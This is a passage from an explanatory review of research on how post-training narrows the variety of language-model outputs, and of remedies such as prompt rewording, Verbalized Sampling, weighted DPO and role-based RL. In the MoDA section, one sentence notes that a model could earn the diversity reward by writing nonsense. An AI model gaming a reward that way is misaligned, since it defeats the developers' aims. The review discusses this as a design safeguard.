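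Retrieval therefore tends to widen the range of accounts when a subject has many independent sources and different requests reach different sources. It narrows the range when one account fills the top results, whether through copying, a data void or the reuse of a model's own answers. The evidence for widening comes entirely from well-documented subjects, because Wright and colleagues left out topics without a reasonably developed Wikipedia article. The question about laboratories in Armenia is a better guide to obscure claims, and Copilot cited the same propaganda network every time it was asked.

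## Can the narrowing be reversed?

Retrieved pages can supply accounts that a model would not give by itself, but a request for a story or a metaphor usually comes without any pages, so the variety has to come from the weights. Post-training may have erased the less common plots, or it may only have made them so unlikely that ordinary requests never produce them. Attempts to reverse the narrowing help distinguish these two possibilities, because if a different prompt can bring a plot back, post-training did not erase it.

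Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is answering and its weights are fixed. This conclusion is broader than their evidence supports, because the only inference-time change they tested was suppressing the Think models' written reasoning. That failed, but they did not test whether rewording the request would help.

Jiang and colleagues came to a similar view in "Artificial Hivemind" and called for solutions in training, after a sampling method called min-p left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about prompts, and that the paper did not test any change to training either.

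Both sides can be partly right. Karouzos and colleagues found that training can narrow a model's answers to a plain request. The same weights can still give a wider range of answers to a different request.

### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request "Write a metaphor about time", each with time and 11 other topics. One added the word "creative", another asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and a third suggested drawing on an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The last told it to consider which metaphor most language models would produce, then choose a different approach. The researchers fixed the wordings in advance and collected 50 answers from each of 15 models for every combination of topic and wording.

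The main measure, effective rank, applies the entropy formula to the directions in which the embeddings vary, so it is high when the variation spreads evenly over many directions. With the poet prompt, it rose on average from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all 15 models together. Each of the five rewordings beat the plain request in 80% to 92% of comparisons across topics and measures. Longer answers can't explain these gains, because the wording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

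The gain in variety of ideas was much less certain. A language model labelled each answer with one main idea. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the two strongest rewordings, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers that the model could not classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and those answers might contain new ideas or just obscure writing. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were good.

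Rewording the prompt clearly weakens the model's preference for its favourite narrative, but part of the measured gain may come from more varied language. The change still takes little effort, and a company that runs a chatbot could add such wording to the system prompt without asking users to do anything.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues developed a more systematic prompt, Verbalized Sampling, to counter the typicality bias they had found in human ratings. If a user asks for a story about a bear, the system prompt tells the model to write five responses, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them from the full distribution. A variant restricts the responses to those with a probability below 0.10. Software can then pick one of the five at random, either with equal chances or weighted by the stated probabilities.

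The argument starts from a model that has collapsed completely, so it always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Suppose that before post-training it produced the ferryman story 50% of the time, the miller's daughter 30% and the flood 20%. When asked for one story, it now always produces the ferryman. When asked for three different stories, it always produces the same list of these three, and picking one with equal odds gives each plot a third of the time. If the model also outputs the original probabilities, using them to weight the pick restores the 50/30/20 split.

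This works only if the model can state those probabilities correctly. In one test, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities nearly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. This fits work on models that cannot sample from distributions they can describe, which found that the two abilities are separate. Even so, a completely collapsed model asked for five stories would write the same five for everyone, so 100 users would see at most five plots.

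For stories, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 100 openings from published books and collected 30 continuations of each. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between the continuations, as a percentage, and had a Claude model score their quality. Averaging their published scores over the nine models gives:

| Request | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One story at a time | 22.3 | 59.7 |
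| "Another" story, repeated within one conversation | 26.0 | 60.3 |
| Five stories in a list | 29.6 | 56.9 |
| Five stories with probabilities | 34.7 | 56.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five with probabilities | 38.2 | 57.4 |
| Five with probabilities, then five more, and so on | 36.0 | 59.0 |

The basic version of the method increased diversity by more than half but lowered quality by about three points. Asking for further batches in the same conversation avoided most of that loss. With the basic version, quality fell by 5.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 6.0 for Llama 3.1 70B, but did not fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3. In poetry, the two larger models in a comparison gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions. The method also takes longer and uses more tokens when a user wants only one story.

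The plain list accounts for nearly 60% of the basic version's gain in diversity. Much of the effect may therefore come from having the earlier stories in the context, where the model can avoid repeating them, rather than from the probabilities.

Human raters noticed less of a difference. They compared pairs of stories by DeepSeek-R1 and rated how different the plots were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Stories from separate requests scored 2.74, those from a plain list 2.76 and those from a list with probabilities 3.06. For jokes by another model, the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so almost all of the increase came from asking for a list. Each story score is based on only 30 pairs.

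Some of the examples show a real change of plot. When asked separately for stories that begin "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three in which a woman named Elara vanishes and a man named Liam finds her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. Familiar names still appeared in the more varied stories for two other openings, which include a Commander Thorne and a scientist called Aris. Gemini often combines those two names for its invented experts.

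The best evidence that post-training left alternatives in the weights comes from Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters and published checkpoints. The base model's diversity on poems was 45.4%. With ordinary requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30% throughout post-training, about two-thirds of the base model's level, so the model after DPO could still produce much more varied poems than it usually wrote. The remaining third may be gone, this prompt may not reach it, or it may have consisted of the base model's failed poems. A similar amount of variety also doesn't mean that the same poems came back.

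*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had little advantage over simply asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. Most of that gap came from the instruction's placement. Moving the plain request into the system prompt reduced its coverage to 76.3%, and also asking for probabilities there raised it slightly. With a small Llama model, asking for probabilities helped a little in either position. These questions have short answers, so the result may not carry over to stories.

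### Why sampling settings do less

Temperature and min-p only adjust probabilities that the model has already computed. A temperature high enough to make a strongly preferred token much less likely also affects every later token, including those where only one word makes sense, so the prose can become incoherent before the plots become varied. A new prompt changes the probabilities the model computes, from the first token onwards.

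Min-p discards every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the fraction is 10% and "ferryman" has a probability of 70%, the cut-off is 7%, so a word with a 20% chance survives. If "ferryman" has a probability of 99%, the cut-off is 9.9% and every other word is discarded. Min-p can make a high temperature safer by removing nonsense, but it cannot add alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues also point to a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, which found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. Min-p's failure in "Artificial Hivemind" is therefore weak evidence against other remedies that don't change the model's weights.

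Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write poems at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Verbalized Sampling gave a better balance of diversity and quality than ordinary requests, and also changing the temperature improved the balance further.

### Giving unusual stories more weight

Changing the training can make a model respond to ordinary requests with more variety. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking SFT examples from more models, though they expect this to slow the loss of diversity without raising its final level. They also suggest RL without a KL penalty, but in the Think model that stage recovered only about 5% of the lost diversity.

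*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) changes DPO so that good stories count for more when they are unusual. It multiplies the usual DPO loss for each pair of stories by a weight that depends on how unusual the preferred story is.

The weight comes from the story's deviation, its average embedding distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. Chung and colleagues rescale the deviations so that the smallest becomes 0 and their sum equals the number of stories. Suppose four stories have deviations of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55. Subtracting 0.30 from each and multiplying by 10 gives weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. A win by the most unusual story then counts five times as much in training as a win by the second most typical one, and a win by the most typical story doesn't count at all.

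They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on human stories from the Reddit writing forum, using readers' votes to decide which of two stories was better. The best model used deviations in both meaning and style. Its stories were nearly as diverse in meaning as the human ones, and they scored almost as high as GPT-4o's on an automatic measure trained on the votes.

Five of the researchers also compared sets of four summarised stories without knowing which model had written them. They could answer that a comparison was too hard to decide, so the percentages do not add up to 100:

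| Comparison | Had the best story | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Weighted DPO against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The second row isolates the effect of the weights, which is much less impressive. The difference in quality could be chance, and the raters barely agreed about which set was more diverse. Most of the advantage over GPT-4o seems to come from the training data, which contain several human stories for each prompt. Even the models trained without the weights were more diverse than GPT-4o, including when GPT-4o was repeatedly told to write something far different from its previous stories. Prompting therefore recovered less variety than training on varied human writing, at least for GPT-4o.

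The weights also need several stories per prompt. When each prompt had at most four, too many winning stories had a weight of zero, and quality fell. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1, or choosing better winning stories, fixed this but reduced the diversity somewhat.

### Training numbered roles to differ

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), from September, describes an RL method called MoDA that puts diversity into the reward. Its system prompt tells the model "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on up to six. The roles have no described personality. For each request, the model answers once in every role, and each answer $i$ receives the reward

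$$r_i=\lambda_q\,q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,d_i+\text{penalties},\qquad d_i=\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}$$

Here $q_i$ measures quality, $e_i$ is the answer's embedding, and the two $\lambda$ values weight quality and diversity. The diversity score $d_i$ is half the cosine distance to the nearest of the other five answers. Suppose three roles write about the ferryman and three about the flood. Stories that share a plot have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the rest have 0.5. Scoring by the average distance would give each story 0.17, although there are only two plots. Scoring by the distance to the nearest story gives each just 0.05, so any role that finds a third plot gains a lot.

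A model could easily earn this reward by writing nonsense, which the factor $g_i$ is meant to prevent. It is 1 if the answer reaches a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, a frozen copy of the original model answers each request five times, and a separate reward model scores the answers. The threshold is the lowest of those scores plus a fraction of the gap between the highest score and the average. The penalties apply to answers that are too long, are in the wrong language, or mention the role. GRPO then treats the six answers as one group.

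In ordinary RL, the model can't tell one attempt at a request from another, so it can vary its answers only by chance. With numbered roles, it can learn to associate different answers with different numbers. Leaving the role out is meant to bring back a single standard answer, which suits questions such as the date of Einstein's birth. That separation is worth testing for side effects, since mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread well beyond the prompt for which training had rewarded them.

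Before the training, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue". Afterwards it gave 40. On open-ended requests not seen in training, the average embedding distance between its answers rose by 265%. The distance was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest version of DivPO, a method that chooses diverse answers as winners and typical answers as losers for DPO. The trained model's average score on seven tests of general ability was also 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's.

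Training rewarded embedding distance, so a large gain on an embedding measure is partly to be expected. The count of blue shades is better evidence because it does not depend on embeddings, but naming a colour is far simpler than inventing a plot.

Other training methods add alternatives or protect existing ones. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues pretraining on varied creative writing before using RL to encourage diversity, so it doesn't rely only on what the model already has. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) add a term to GRPO that keeps several high-reward answers available, though they tested it on optimisation and mathematics. *PRISM* (2026), a method with the same name as the collection of conversations about values, lets developers request different kinds of answer, and it preserved variety during RL on mathematics and code.

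### The same emotional arc in different stories

These training methods mostly define variety by the distance between embeddings, which can miss features that matter to a reader. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked at two such features, the emotional arc (the order in which a story's feelings rise and fall) and the type of opening. Both still converged in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

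The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data implicitly favour certain arcs and openings, and that training exploits and amplifies this. Weighting by deviation might not stop it. Suppose readers often prefer stories that begin with a sensory detail and end in quiet reconciliation. A ferryman story and an astronaut story can both fit this pattern but have embeddings that are far apart because their subjects differ. The astronaut story then gets a high weight for being unusual, and the model learns the familiar opening and ending along with the new subject.

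In their work on narrative flattening, Li and colleagues make the related criticism that measures based on words and embeddings do not specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. A developer could add the emotional arc to the diversity reward, but would first have to decide that it matters and find a reliable way to measure it. The same is true of every other feature of a story that training might narrow.
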